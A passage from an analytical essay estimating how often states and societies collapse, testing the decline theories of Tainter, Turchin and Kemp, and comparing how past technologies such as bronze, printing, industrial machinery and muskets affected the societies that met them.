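This works only if 200 years is the median. If it is the mean, the yearly risk is about 1/200, or 0.5 per cent, and the risk over a century is 39 per cent. The mean is longer than the median because a few very long-lived states raise it, and popular accounts often confuse the two. The table converts the mean lifespans from several lists to risks, assuming a constant yearly risk each time.

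| List | Mean lifespan | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman, 42 empires | 220 years | 0.45% | 37% |
| Harper, 87 civilisations | 286 years | 0.35% | 30% |
| Ciliberti, 168 empires | 298 years | 0.34% | 29% |
| Crisis Database | 201 years | 0.50% | 39% |
| Empires of over 1 million square kilometres | 155 years | 0.65% | 48% |

The last row uses a figure that Kemp gave to NZCity. Larger states evidently did not last longer. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of the premodern Old World, likewise produced very large states that lasted no longer than small ones. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, all these figures are too high for a young state, perhaps by a factor of two, and too low for an old one.

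A bigger error is to read the table as a list of societies that collapsed. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE. That is 2,132 years, so if the dynasties had followed one another without overlap, the hazard would be 22/2,132, or about 1 per cent a year. Counting the imperial system instead gives one ending in the same period, or 0.05 per cent a year, and counting Chinese society gives none. *Key concepts*, the guidance that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge publishes for MOROS, warns that the dataset does not yet separate collapses from changes of elite or simple losses of independence. The centre also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years.

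In the Old World simulation's standard runs, 30 per cent of states broke down from within and neighbours annexed the rest. If the same proportion held in reality, the risk of internal breakdown would be roughly 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent a century. The risk of collapse from within is probably lower, since an internal breakdown can end with a new dynasty and most of the population alive. But conquest sometimes did bring catastrophe, so the annexations cannot all be excluded.

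### Modern states

According to Fazal's *State Death* (2007), half the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist. Over those 191 years, the average rate of loss was 1 − 0.5^(1/191), or 0.36 per cent a year, almost exactly the premodern rate. But the risk was far from constant, because disappearances have been rare since 1945. If all of them had come before then, the rate would have been 0.54 per cent a year up to 1945 and zero afterwards.

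Many states disappeared without any disaster. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* lists 363 states, including 100 that earlier lists had missed, and attributes the fall in the number of states up to 1912 to accession, conquest and unification. Tuscany, for example, stopped being a separate state in 1860, when its voters chose to join the kingdom that became Italy.

By a rough count, states have disappeared at a rate of 0.05 to 0.09 per cent a year since 1945, or 5 to 8 per cent a century. That is at most about a quarter of the premodern figure. The world has had an average of about 145 independent states over those 81 years, or some 11,700 state-years. Between six and ten states disappeared in that time, depending on whether the list includes cases such as Tibet and Zanzibar.

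Fazal attributes the fate of states largely to political geography and changing norms about conquest. States caught between two rivals were especially likely to disappear. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) confirms this but finds no separate effect of territorial disputes. So states now rarely disappear at least partly because they have mostly stopped conquering each other, though Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows that they could start again.

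A state can also stop working while it still formally exists. Somalia had no functioning central government for years after 1991 but remained a member of the United Nations. Carter's *Birth Legacies and State Failure* summarises research showing that failed and failing states provide fewer essential services and have slower economic growth. The State Failure Task Force, which the US government set up in 1994, found fewer than 20 cases between 1955 and 1998 in which central authority collapsed for several years. With about 130 countries over 43 years, or 5,590 country-years, that is at most 0.36 per cent per country per year.

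By this measure, modern states may have done little better than ancient ones. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the ancient one includes mere changes of dynasty. Still, counting only the countries that vanished makes the modern world look safer than it is, because international recognition now preserves states that a neighbour would once have absorbed.

Changes of regime are far more common than either. *Cliophysics* (2010) analysed how long modern governments keep the same level of democracy and found that most changed to some degree within five years. A median of five years or less means a hazard of at least 13 per cent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/5)). Historians who date the ancient world by its dynasties are counting something between a change of regime and the disappearance of a country. A fair comparison would use the same kind of event for both periods. The stricter version of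 MOROS allows this, because its list runs to 2021 and it applies the same 25-year test to ancient and modern states.

The effect of age is also unclear in the modern data. *Cliophysics* found a U-shaped hazard in some countries, high for new regimes, flat for a while and then rising, but other patterns elsewhere. More than 70 per cent of the countries with the U shape scored as seriously or extremely fragile. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Francis Fukuyama's observation that the United States had far more success rebuilding Germany and Japan after 1945 than building states from scratch, and attributes this to their long experience of statehood. Germany and Japan were also industrial economies with educated workforces before the war, so the age of their states may explain little of the difference.

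### Ten states in one decade

None of these rates is the probability of a global collapse. Suppose that ten large states hold most of the world's power and that each has the premodern median lifespan of 200 years. The chance that a given one ends within a decade is 1 − 0.5^(10/200) = 0.034. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten end in the same decade is

0.034^10 ≈ 2 × 10^−15

or about 2 in a million billion. Making each state ten times as fragile, with a 34 per cent chance of ending in the decade, raises the result only to about 2 in 100,000.

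If a shared event such as a nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance per decade of ending all ten states at once, the total chance that all ten fail in the same decade becomes almost exactly 1 in 1,000, practically all of it from that event. Doubling or halving each state's ordinary hazard would not noticeably change that total. Whether states become more likely to fail as they get older therefore hardly affects the chance that they all fail together, though it matters a good deal for the future of any one country.

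Conquest makes the figure that assumes states end independently even less useful, because when one state conquers another, the conqueror survives. If states most often end by annexation, their most common ending cannot happen to all of them at once.

The endings of real states do cluster, however. Several states around the eastern Mediterranean fell within decades of one another at the end of the Bronze Age, and MOROS uses 1177 BCE as a rough date for all of them. On the shortest list of states that have disappeared since 1945, five of the six ended between 1990 and 1992: East Germany, South Yemen, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. If the six endings had fallen at random across the 27 three-year periods since 1945, the chance of five landing in the same period would be about 6 × (1/27)^4, or 1 in 90,000. All five countries were under communist rule at the start of 1989, and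 they ended as the Soviet system broke down. Yugoslavia's end brought war and the Soviet Union's brought years of hardship, but Czechoslovakia split by agreement and East Germany joined a richer neighbour.

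## Testing theories of decline from within

Lists of how long states lasted can be used to estimate how often states end, but not why. Joseph Tainter, Peter Turchin and Luke Kemp each argue that societies weaken from within, and that a drought or invasion only finishes them off. Tainter blames the rising cost of complexity, Turchin a surplus of ambitious people, and Kemp inequality and coercion. Roman (2023) points out in *Theories and Models* that class conflict and bad leadership exist in every society all the time, so theories of this kind cannot use them alone to explain why a society collapsed when it did. A useful theory needs an indicator that rises before a decline and stays low in societies that carry on.

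### Tainter and the cost of solving problems

In Tainter's account, societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, rules, roads and garrisons, all of which take labour and energy to maintain. People try the easy, effective solutions first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less, until the next addition uses more than it brings in. By then reserves are thin, and the society may collapse under a shock it could once have absorbed. Many taxpayers may also prefer a simpler life to paying for the existing system. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in treasure and grain, but the empire then had to support its frontier garrisons every year from what its farmers grew. Emperors covered the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins, and by the 260s the main silver coin was only a few per cent silver.

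Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned this idea into a simulation. Its 400 nodes represent family lines and are joined by random links. All begin as labourers, who produce energy. At each step a random shock cuts the available resource, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. Whenever energy per node falls below what the society needs, one labourer becomes an administrator, who stops producing energy but makes every linked labourer more productive.

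A simplified version shows why the gains run out. Suppose a labourer produces 1 unit alone and 1.5 units with an administrator's help. If the first administrator is linked to eight labourers, the society loses the 1 unit that person used to produce and gains 8 × 0.5 = 4, a net gain of 3. Later administrators are drawn from labourers who already have help, so appointing each one loses 1.5 units. If only two of the labourers linked to a new administrator still lack help, the gain is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the society is half a unit worse off. That deepens the shortage, which leads to another appointment, until everyone is an administrator and nobody produces anything.

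The basic model comes close to assuming collapse, because administrators can never go back to productive work. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that this hardwires the result. When they let nodes switch roles at random, collapse became unlikely once more than about one node in the whole network switched per step. But with a switching rate of 2 per cent, slightly more than half the nodes ended up as administrators, and output settled at about half of what the society needed. The model counts only zero output as collapse. If the threshold were halved output, this society would arguably have collapsed too.

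Tainter defends the assumption that complexity only increases by arguing that societies rarely simplify themselves on purpose, though his own account of Byzantium's recovery shows that they can. Schunck and colleagues also cite a simulation of competing premodern societies in which greater complexity made collapse less likely. In that simulation, the food supply limited the number of warriors, so the unproductive class could not grow indefinitely. The danger of complexity in these models depends largely on whether something limits its growth.

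Measuring complexity is harder than modelling it. The markers Roman lists from Tainter, including social ranks, specialised jobs, monuments, trade, information flows and territory, have no common unit. Schunck and colleagues use the share of administrators instead, and concede that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce. They mention that American administrative regulations grew by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000. But a page count measures cost at best, since one page might ban a poison and another might specify a form.

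Research is one of the few activities where economists can measure both the effort and the return. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and wages. They found that across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Productivity growth had therefore dropped to 56 per cent (23/41) of its earlier rate. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

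This is good evidence of diminishing returns but much weaker evidence of approaching collapse. The 41-fold fall is in percentage growth per researcher, and one per cent of a large economy is worth more than one per cent of a small one. American output grew roughly fifteenfold over the same period, so the value each researcher added fell by a factor of about 41/15, or 2.7. Tainter's mechanism also requires the next addition of complexity to cost more than it yields. Economists usually estimate that the benefits of research to society are several times its cost, so research seems to be a long way from that point.

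In this theory, new technology can postpone decline because an invention or a new energy source raises what each addition yields. In the network model, the productivity of labourers with an administrator most strongly influenced how long a society lasted. AI could have a similar effect on research if software does work that would otherwise require the number of people to double every 13 years. It would also add overheads, such as power stations, regulators and security staff.

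Anyone can check some of Tainter's signs by comparing what a society spends on a service with what it gets. The United States spent about 5 per cent of its output on health in 1960 and spends about 18 per cent now, while life expectancy has risen from about 70 to 79. But Japan spends about 11 per cent and has a life expectancy of about 84, so the American figures may reflect a badly organised health system more than a general limit on what health spending can achieve. Another sign is how much energy a society gets for each unit it spends obtaining it. A ratio of 20 leaves 95 per cent for other uses (1 − 1/20), and a ratio of 3 leaves 67 per cent. Schunck and colleagues cite an estimate that a sustainable society needs a ratio well above 3.

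### Turchin and the surplus of would-be elites

Turchin's structural-demographic theory builds on a model that the sociologist Jack Goldstone published in 1986. The process it describes starts when workers are plentiful and wages lag behind the economy. The relative wage, a typical wage divided by output per head, can fall even while wages rise. If wages go up by 10 per cent and output per head by 50 per cent, the relative wage drops by 27 per cent (1.1/1.5 = 0.73). Employers and owners keep the difference, so more people become rich or highly educated and expect positions of power, but the number of such positions grows more slowly. Disappointed candidates form rival factions and recruit discontented workers, while the state goes into debt and loses public trust. A police killing or a disputed election can then set off unrest that it would not have caused in calmer times.

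Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine these pressures in a Political Stress Indicator, which multiplies three parts:

Popular distress = (1 / relative wage) × share of people in cities × share of people aged 20–29

Elite competition = (1 / relative elite income) × (number of elites / number of government jobs)

State weakness = (public debt / GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

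Because the three parts are multiplied together, a 25 per cent rise in each almost doubles the total (1.25³ = 1.95). Most of the inputs come from published statistics, but the model calculates the number of elites from the relative wage, assuming that low wages produce more elites. It then divides the economy's surplus among them to get their income. The number of elites therefore enters the second part twice, so doubling that number quadruples the second part. Much of the indicator is derived from a single wage series using several assumptions.

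In a short letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin forecast that western Europe and the United States would probably become less stable over the next ten years. To check this, Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent ones of more than 100) up to 2018. Both increased about tenfold in the United States and Britain after 2010, and they also rose in France, Italy and Spain. The forecast deserves credit because violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years before the rise, and extending that trend would have given the wrong prediction.

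It is less clear how much credit the theory deserves. Turchin published the full American model only in 2013, and the indicator's curve in the later assessment is based on data up to 2011. According to Futurism's *2010 scientific paper predicted 2020 shitshow*, the letter also relied on 50-year cycles of instability. American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so adding fifty years to 1970 would have given the same forecast without any knowledge of wages or elites. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast came from the structural model, and they deliberately leave the cycle out of their test.

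The rise has other possible explanations. The 2008 financial crisis hit all five countries, and social media made protests easier to organise and easier for journalists to find. Turchin and Korotayev had full models for only two of the countries, yet unrest rose in much the same way in the other three. They compared their protest data with a second database only up to 2010, so the evidence for the jump comes from a single source.

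Turchin's forecast was also loosely worded, with no probability and no threshold for instability. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s. A decade of mostly peaceful protest counts as a success for the forecast, as a civil war would have. In June 2020, Chan (2020) described it in *Time* as a prediction that unrest would sweep the country in 2020, a far more specific claim than Turchin had made about the decade.

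Independent tests are rare. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works mainly about the theory, of which 16 applied it to a case and only two set out to test it. Most applications reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad one. In one of the two tests, Turchin and Korotayev check their own side's forecast. The other, Georgescu's *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023), uses American data to test whether surplus labour lowers relative wages and multiplies elites, and whether too many elites then cause instability. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report that Georgescu identified conditions that limit the theory's use outside farming societies.

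Even when the pressures are high, the outcome varies. Goldstone (2023), who admits to a "rather strong vested interest" in the theory's success, reports Turchin's finding that 75 per cent of past societies with this pattern suffered a violent breakdown such as a revolution or civil war. His paper, *A review essay on End Times*, also retells Turchin's comparison of three former Soviet countries. Mass protests in Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020 faded within a year because soldiers and officials stayed loyal. In Ukraine in 2014, soldiers and officials split and the president fled, but the state survived. Only about 5 per cent of crises in the Crisis Database ended in collapse, so a high stress score is a much better reason to expect unrest than collapse.

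The indicator has no term for technology, which affects it mainly through wages and jobs. Machines that replace workers lower the relative wage, and software that replaces junior lawyers or analysts removes jobs that graduates were counting on. Either would speed up the process, while an invention that made labour scarce would slow it down.

State weakness is the easiest component for readers to calculate themselves, by multiplying federal debt as a share of GDP by the share of people who distrust the government. In 1964 American federal debt was about 46 per cent of GDP and 23 per cent of people did not trust the government, according to the Pew Research Center's polls, so the result is 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.11. In 2024 the figures were about 122 and 78 per cent, which gives 0.95, roughly nine times as much. Japan's public debt is about twice as large as America's relative to its economy, yet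 riots there are very rare, so one high component is weak evidence of unrest on its own.

### Kemp and the unequal state

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that most states began as something like protection rackets. Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, sets out three conditions that let one group dominate the rest: resources that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise, such as bronze swords; and land that is hard to leave. Rulers take more and more, inequality grows, and rivals fight over the top positions. Leaders then act to stay in power instead of solving problems. Eventually a drought, a rebellion or an invasion brings down a state that has few defenders left.

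Archaeologists can look for inequality in the sizes of houses, the contents of graves and the number of monuments. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey, people lived in houses of similar size for around a thousand years. Economists estimate that its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one household has everything), then doubled within three centuries. The site was empty within a few more centuries.

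Roman's objection applies strongly here, because almost every large premodern state was unequal. If inequality rose before 90 per cent of collapses, but also rose over a comparable period in 80 per cent of the states that survived, then seeing it rise would multiply the odds of collapse by only 90/80, or about 1.1. The other places that Wismayer names as following the pattern, including Cahokia in North America and Tiwanaku in the Andes, all fell, so they don't show how often inequality rose in states that survived. In *The Cost of Greatness*, a mostly favourable review, Kilian (2025) finds the arguments persuasive but says the book's value is "not necessarily in the absolute accuracy of its analysis".

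Kemp also drew on Seshat, a historical databank whose coding can mislead. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a 2019 *Nature* paper that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before moralising gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had recorded them as evidence that such gods were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the paper was retracted in 2021.

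Kemp also claims that past collapses often helped ordinary people. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were 8 centimetres shorter than earlier trends in their regions would have predicted, and they grew taller again after it fell. But in *Health and Wealth in the Roman Empire*, Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) found that health worsened as the population grew, even though diets improved, and blamed the diseases of a crowded, well-connected empire. Some of the later gain in height may therefore have come from the fall in population. Average height also doesn't reflect other losses, such as the disappearance of good pottery and tiled roofs.

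Kemp's modern example is Somalia, where, he told Wismayer, maternal mortality dropped by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent in the decade after the government fell in 1991. But that government was a dictatorship that had been fighting its own citizens, and a famine in 1992 killed some 200,000 people. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the survivors of a predatory state sometimes do better without it.

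Kemp expects a global collapse to be far worse than earlier ones. Premodern farmers who lost their government usually still had their fields and seed, whereas most people today buy their food, and much of the harvest depends on factory-made fertiliser. Nuclear weapons would also outlast the governments that control them. Tainter argued in 1988 that the next collapse would have to be global, because a modern country that began to collapse alone would be absorbed or propped up by its neighbours. No past case can test either argument, since earlier collapses were regional. However, Kilian quotes a passage from Kemp's book in which a "deep collapse" could make room for democracy. Kilian hopes such a collapse would not involve nuclear war or extreme heating.

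Technology could either weaken a state or help it last. Kemp's book describes a "Silicon Goliath" in which data is a new resource for states and companies to seize, and Wismayer adds autonomous drones and mass surveillance. By Kemp's theory, these should increase inequality and so weaken the state from within. But a ruler with good surveillance and autonomous weapons needs less loyalty from soldiers and officials, and could stay in power for longer. The theory could fit both a surveillance state that lasted for centuries and one that fell within a decade, unless Kemp says in advance which to expect.

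The World Inequality Database publishes the income and wealth shares of the richest people in most countries. Inequality has risen since 1980 within the United States and many other countries. But Kemp treats the whole world as a single "Global Goliath", and global inequality has fallen, largely because Asia grew richer. The World Bank estimates that the global Gini coefficient fell from about 0.70 in 1990 to 0.62 in 2019.

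### Looking for warning signs before a break

Tainter, Turchin and Kemp all describe weakness that builds up before anything visibly breaks. If they are right, a society should recover more and more slowly from small shocks as the break approaches. If 30 per cent of a disturbance carries over each year, only 3 per cent remains after three years (0.3³), but if 80 per cent carries over, 51 per cent remains. As recovery slows, each year looks more like the one before, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The swings also get bigger, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. With the same shocks, the variance is about 2.5 times as large when 80 per cent carries over as when 30 per cent does (1/(1 − 0.8²) compared with 1/(1 − 0.3²)).

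Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for these signs among maize farmers in the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300 CE. Tree rings in surviving timbers show when builders felled each tree, so the yearly count is a rough measure of construction. Construction came in long bursts, and between them communities broke up and people changed where they lived, how they built and what their pottery looked like.

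The team removed the long-term trend from each burst and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both rose before four of the five breaks. To test whether chance could explain the rise in autocorrelation, the team made 1,000 randomised versions of each series and estimated a combined probability of 0.0038. Climate alone was a poor explanation for the breaks, because some earlier slumps in the maize harvest were worse than those that came with a break. Other research on part of the region found that wealth inequality had peaked before three of the outbreaks of violence, which fits Kemp's and Turchin's theories reasonably well.

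The fifth break most resembled a collapse. In the late 1200s the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners area, and the warning signs that had appeared before the other four breaks were erratic before this one. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the exodus to outside pressures, including a severe climatic downturn, though they note that the series was short and noisy. They also used the data to pick the dates of the breaks first, then examined the years before each one. That shows how often a break had a warning, but not how often the same signs appeared and no break followed.

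A modern country has better records than the Pueblo farmers left, but they cover a much shorter span. Pew's question about trust in the American government goes back only to 1958, so it gives fewer than 70 yearly points, barely more than one of the 60-year windows. Monthly polls and protest counts supply more points, but they measure how quickly a country recovers from events in the news, which may have little to do with how it would cope with a failed harvest or a war.

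## Comparing earlier technological changes

Tainter, Turchin and Kemp treat new technology as one of many influences on a society that may already be weakening. A more direct way to judge the danger is to take societies that met a major new technology and count how many collapsed. The choice of examples can decide the answer, because people tend to think first of cases that fit their view of technology, such as muskets if they fear it or electric light if they trust it. It is therefore safer to start from a list compiled for another purpose.

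### Twenty-four technologies

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar tried to explain the West's growth over 10,000 years. They identified 24 general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that spread through most of an economy and make many later inventions possible. Ten are older than 1750: domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron, the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing. The other fourteen run from the steam engine and the factory to the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

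The same three economists later defended the idea of general purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Such a technology must have many applications and no close substitute, develop alongside a cluster of supporting technologies, and enable many others. It must also usually change the economy, and often politics too. It typically starts crude and improves. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) asked why the wheel is on the list but the ball bearing is not. Bekar and colleagues accept that the boundary is a matter of degree and that nobody can date these technologies exactly, though the electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990.

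Here, a collapse means that a society lost at least a fifth of its people or output, or all government above the village, for at least fifty years across an area at least as large as a small modern country. It counts only if the society was using the technology and the technology was the main cause. None of the 24 technologies has clearly led to a collapse. Belarus lost about a quarter of its people in the Second World War, which engines and aircraft made far deadlier, but its population was back to the pre-war level about thirty years later.

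Looser rules allow four candidates. Shennan and colleagues (2013) found that European populations boomed after farming arrived and then fell sharply, and they found no link to climate. Iron came into use around the time several Bronze Age states fell, printing preceded Europe's wars of religion, and sailing ships carried Europeans to the Americas. Counting all four gives 4 out of 24, or 17 per cent.

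Finding no collapses among the 24 technologies would not mean that the risk is zero. If each had a 12 per cent chance of causing a collapse, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none (0.88^24 = 0.047), so the record can't comfortably rule out a risk that high. The 24 are also not independent, since steam engines, factories, railways and steamships all belonged to one upheaval. About ten episodes remain after merging related technologies and excluding biotechnology and nanotechnology, which are too recent to judge. By the same reasoning, ten episodes can't rule out a risk of up to 26 per cent each (0.74^10 = 0.049), and the loose count becomes 4 out of 10.

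Survivorship bias affects the list as well. A technology that ruined its first adopters would probably never have spread widely enough to be included. The list also contains no weapons, so it is a poor guide to nuclear or biological ones. For the wheel or smelting, the evidence is so thin that archaeologists could easily miss a collapse, or fail to connect it to the technology.

### New weapons and the Bronze Age palaces

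The Iron Age in the eastern Mediterranean began around the time that the Mycenaean palaces and the Hittite Empire, which ruled much of what is now Turkey, collapsed. But iron spread too late to explain their fall. According to figures from a 1993 book by the historian Robert Drews, reported in the review *The end of the Bronze Age* (1994), iron accounted for 3 per cent of weapons in the twelfth century BCE, 20 per cent in the eleventh and 54 per cent in the tenth.

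Drews blames a different military change. In his account, Bronze Age kings relied on chariots, which served as moving platforms for archers and were expensive to keep. By one estimate, a single chariot team needed the grain from 8 to 10 acres of good land. The Hittite king could field 3,500 chariots, so feeding the teams alone would have taken some 30,000 acres. Shortly before 1200 BCE, Drews argues, raiders from outside the kingdoms discovered that large groups of men on foot could beat chariots. They threw javelins while running, which made them hard targets, and fought at close range with long slashing swords. With these cheaper weapons, he argues, the raiders defeated the kingdoms and burned their cities.

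The main battle that Drews cites fits his explanation badly. In 1208 BCE a Libyan army with many northern auxiliaries invaded Egypt. The Egyptians captured 9,111 swords, which suggests large-scale infantry fighting, but the invaders lost, with about 10,000 dead. The reviewer could not see how such a defeat would have advertised the new tactics. Egypt also used chariots, and it beat back seaborne raiders about thirty years later, so reliance on chariots cannot by itself explain why other kingdoms fell.

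The destruction was less widespread than Drews believed. The archaeologist Jesse Millek checked 153 destructions that scholars had dated to around 1200 BCE, and found that 94 of them (61 per cent) were misdated, assumed on little evidence or unsupported by the excavation reports. The same was true of 31 of the 60 destructions that Drews listed.

Most specialists now attribute the Late Bronze Age collapse to a combination of causes. Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a review of a book by the archaeologist Eric Cline, mentions drought, earthquakes, famine, disease and invasion. The historian Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, points to evidence that the 1190s were unusually dry. Greece and Anatolia, which depended on rain, suffered much more than Egypt and Mesopotamia, which irrigated their fields. Devereaux also thinks the trouble spread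 through trade, because every king needed copper and tin to arm his soldiers and the two rarely occur in the same place. That would make dependence on bronze part of the problem, but tin still reached the southern Levant after 1200 BCE, so the trade cannot have broken down everywhere.

*Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline, 2024) compares eight societies that lived through the end of the Late Bronze Age. The Hittites and Mycenaeans collapsed almost completely, the Assyrians and Babylonians proved resilient, and the Cypriots and Phoenicians changed and eventually did well. Cline objects to calling the whole period a "transition" because the word hides how much people suffered. New weapons may have contributed to the collapses, but the evidence does not support treating them as the main cause.

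### Printing and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and Martin Luther's protest against the Church in 1517 spread quickly in print. The economist Jared Rubin (2014) compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Richer and more literate cities were more likely to attract both printers and reformers, so a simple comparison would be misleading. To better isolate the press's effect, Rubin used distance from Mainz, which affected how early a press arrived but was less likely to affect religion directly. He estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

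The religious division contributed to the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), which killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire, a league of mostly German-speaking states in central Europe. The population took until the early eighteenth century to recover. The loss was large and lasting enough to count as a collapse under the rule above, although the Empire survived until 1806.

It is much more doubtful that printing was the main cause. The war began some 170 years after Gutenberg's press, and dynastic rivalry drove much of it, with Catholic France fighting on the Protestant side. Followers of the reformer Jan Hus fought a long religious war in Bohemia from 1419, before the press existed. China had printed books for centuries without a similar series of wars. Printing also brought large benefits. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) found that cities that gained a press in the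 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

### Machines, wages and growth

Much better statistics exist for the Industrial Revolution. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, so the country clearly did not collapse. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen examines how workers fared during the period. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial Manchester in 1845.

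| Britain | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

In the first sixty years, wages fell by 23 per cent relative to output per worker (1.12/1.46 = 0.77). Over the whole 120 years they nearly kept pace, rising about 2.5-fold while output per worker rose 2.8-fold. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, so the gains went first to its owners. The owners reinvested much of their profit, and wages rose quickly once there was enough capital to match the new methods. The economic historian Gregory Clark's wage series rises faster in the early decades, which would make the pause in wage growth shorter or less severe.

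Steam power probably did not cause most of this. As Mokyr notes, *Economic Transformations* itself treats steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution before 1830. Textile machinery and factories changed work more in those years.

Some workers fared far worse than the average wage suggests. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820, roughly 4 per cent of the workforce. Their typical earnings had fallen from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8. If 4 per cent of workers lose 60 per cent of an average wage, the national average falls by only 2.4 per cent. About 13 years of wage growth at the slow rate of the time would offset that, so the national figures would show only a brief pause even though whole towns had lost their living.

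US economic growth is the usual evidence that societies can absorb one technology after another. The economist Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), shows that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $2,800 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. That is an 18-fold rise, or 2 per cent a year. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time, yet the growth trend hardly changed. Large technological changes evidently need not derail an economy, although the steady trend also suggests that they do not speed up growth for long.

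The United States is a favourable example, however, because people study it partly for its success. Argentina was about as rich as Germany in 1913, adopted most of the same technologies and fell far behind. The American average also does not show losses that were catastrophic for particular groups. Native Americans' land fell by 65 per cent, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million by 1934, during decades of normal national growth. Earlier, the cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seed, had made slave plantations far more profitable. The number of enslaved people rose from about 0.7 million in 1790 to 4 million in 1860, while the national economy grew. The gin is not among the 24 technologies because it had only one use.

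### Technologies that arrived with a stronger rival

Britain and the United States developed much of their new technology themselves, and no foreign power was using it to conquer them. Societies whose rivals had a technology before they did often fared far worse.

Some Māori tribes in New Zealand obtained muskets from European traders before others did. From 1818 to the early 1830s they used them against their neighbours, which meant every tribe had to trade for guns of its own. NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, suggests that these wars may have killed more than 18,000 people out of perhaps 100,000. *The musket-wars period*, an entry in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, puts deaths from direct and indirect causes at around 20,000, but notes that nobody knows the true figure. A loss of about a fifth of the population is borderline under the threshold used here.

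Muskets may not have been the only cause of the fighting, since it grew out of existing rivalries. Historians also debate how much potatoes, another European import, contributed, because they could feed war parties on long campaigns. The wars died down as muskets spread and no tribe could count on an advantage.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had no time to catch up. They had given up warfare centuries earlier. Two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded in 1835 and conquered them, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 in 1835 to 101 in 1862.

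The three-masted sailing ship did even greater damage outside Europe. In Europe it brought trade, insurance and joint-stock companies, and turned fishing towns into banking centres. Bekar and colleagues include the shipment of slaves from West Africa among the trades it created. It also carried conquerors and new diseases to the Americas. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that about 90 per cent had died by around 1600.

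| Society | How the technology arrived | Change in population |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1780–1840 | Built its own machines | Roughly doubled |
| Japan, 1872–1912 | Bought and copied it under foreign pressure | Up about 45% |
| Māori, 1818 to early 1830s | Traded for muskets, some tribes before others | About 20% killed |
| Moriori, 1835–1862 | Invaders brought muskets | Down 94% |
| Peoples of the Americas, 1492–1600 | Conquerors brought ships, guns and diseases | Down about 90% |

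Disease makes the last row hard to interpret. Most of the dead in the Americas never faced a European weapon, and epidemics could have followed peaceful contact too. Ships made that contact possible, but they were a much less direct cause of death than muskets were in New Zealand.

Societies can face a stronger rival without disaster, as Japan did. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and the shogun's government fell in 1868. The new rulers kept control, hired foreign engineers and built railways, factories and a modern navy. Japan underwent a state termination and a transformation, but not a collapse. It had a large population, a working administration and many literate people, and it had already lived through the Eurasian diseases that devastated the Americas.

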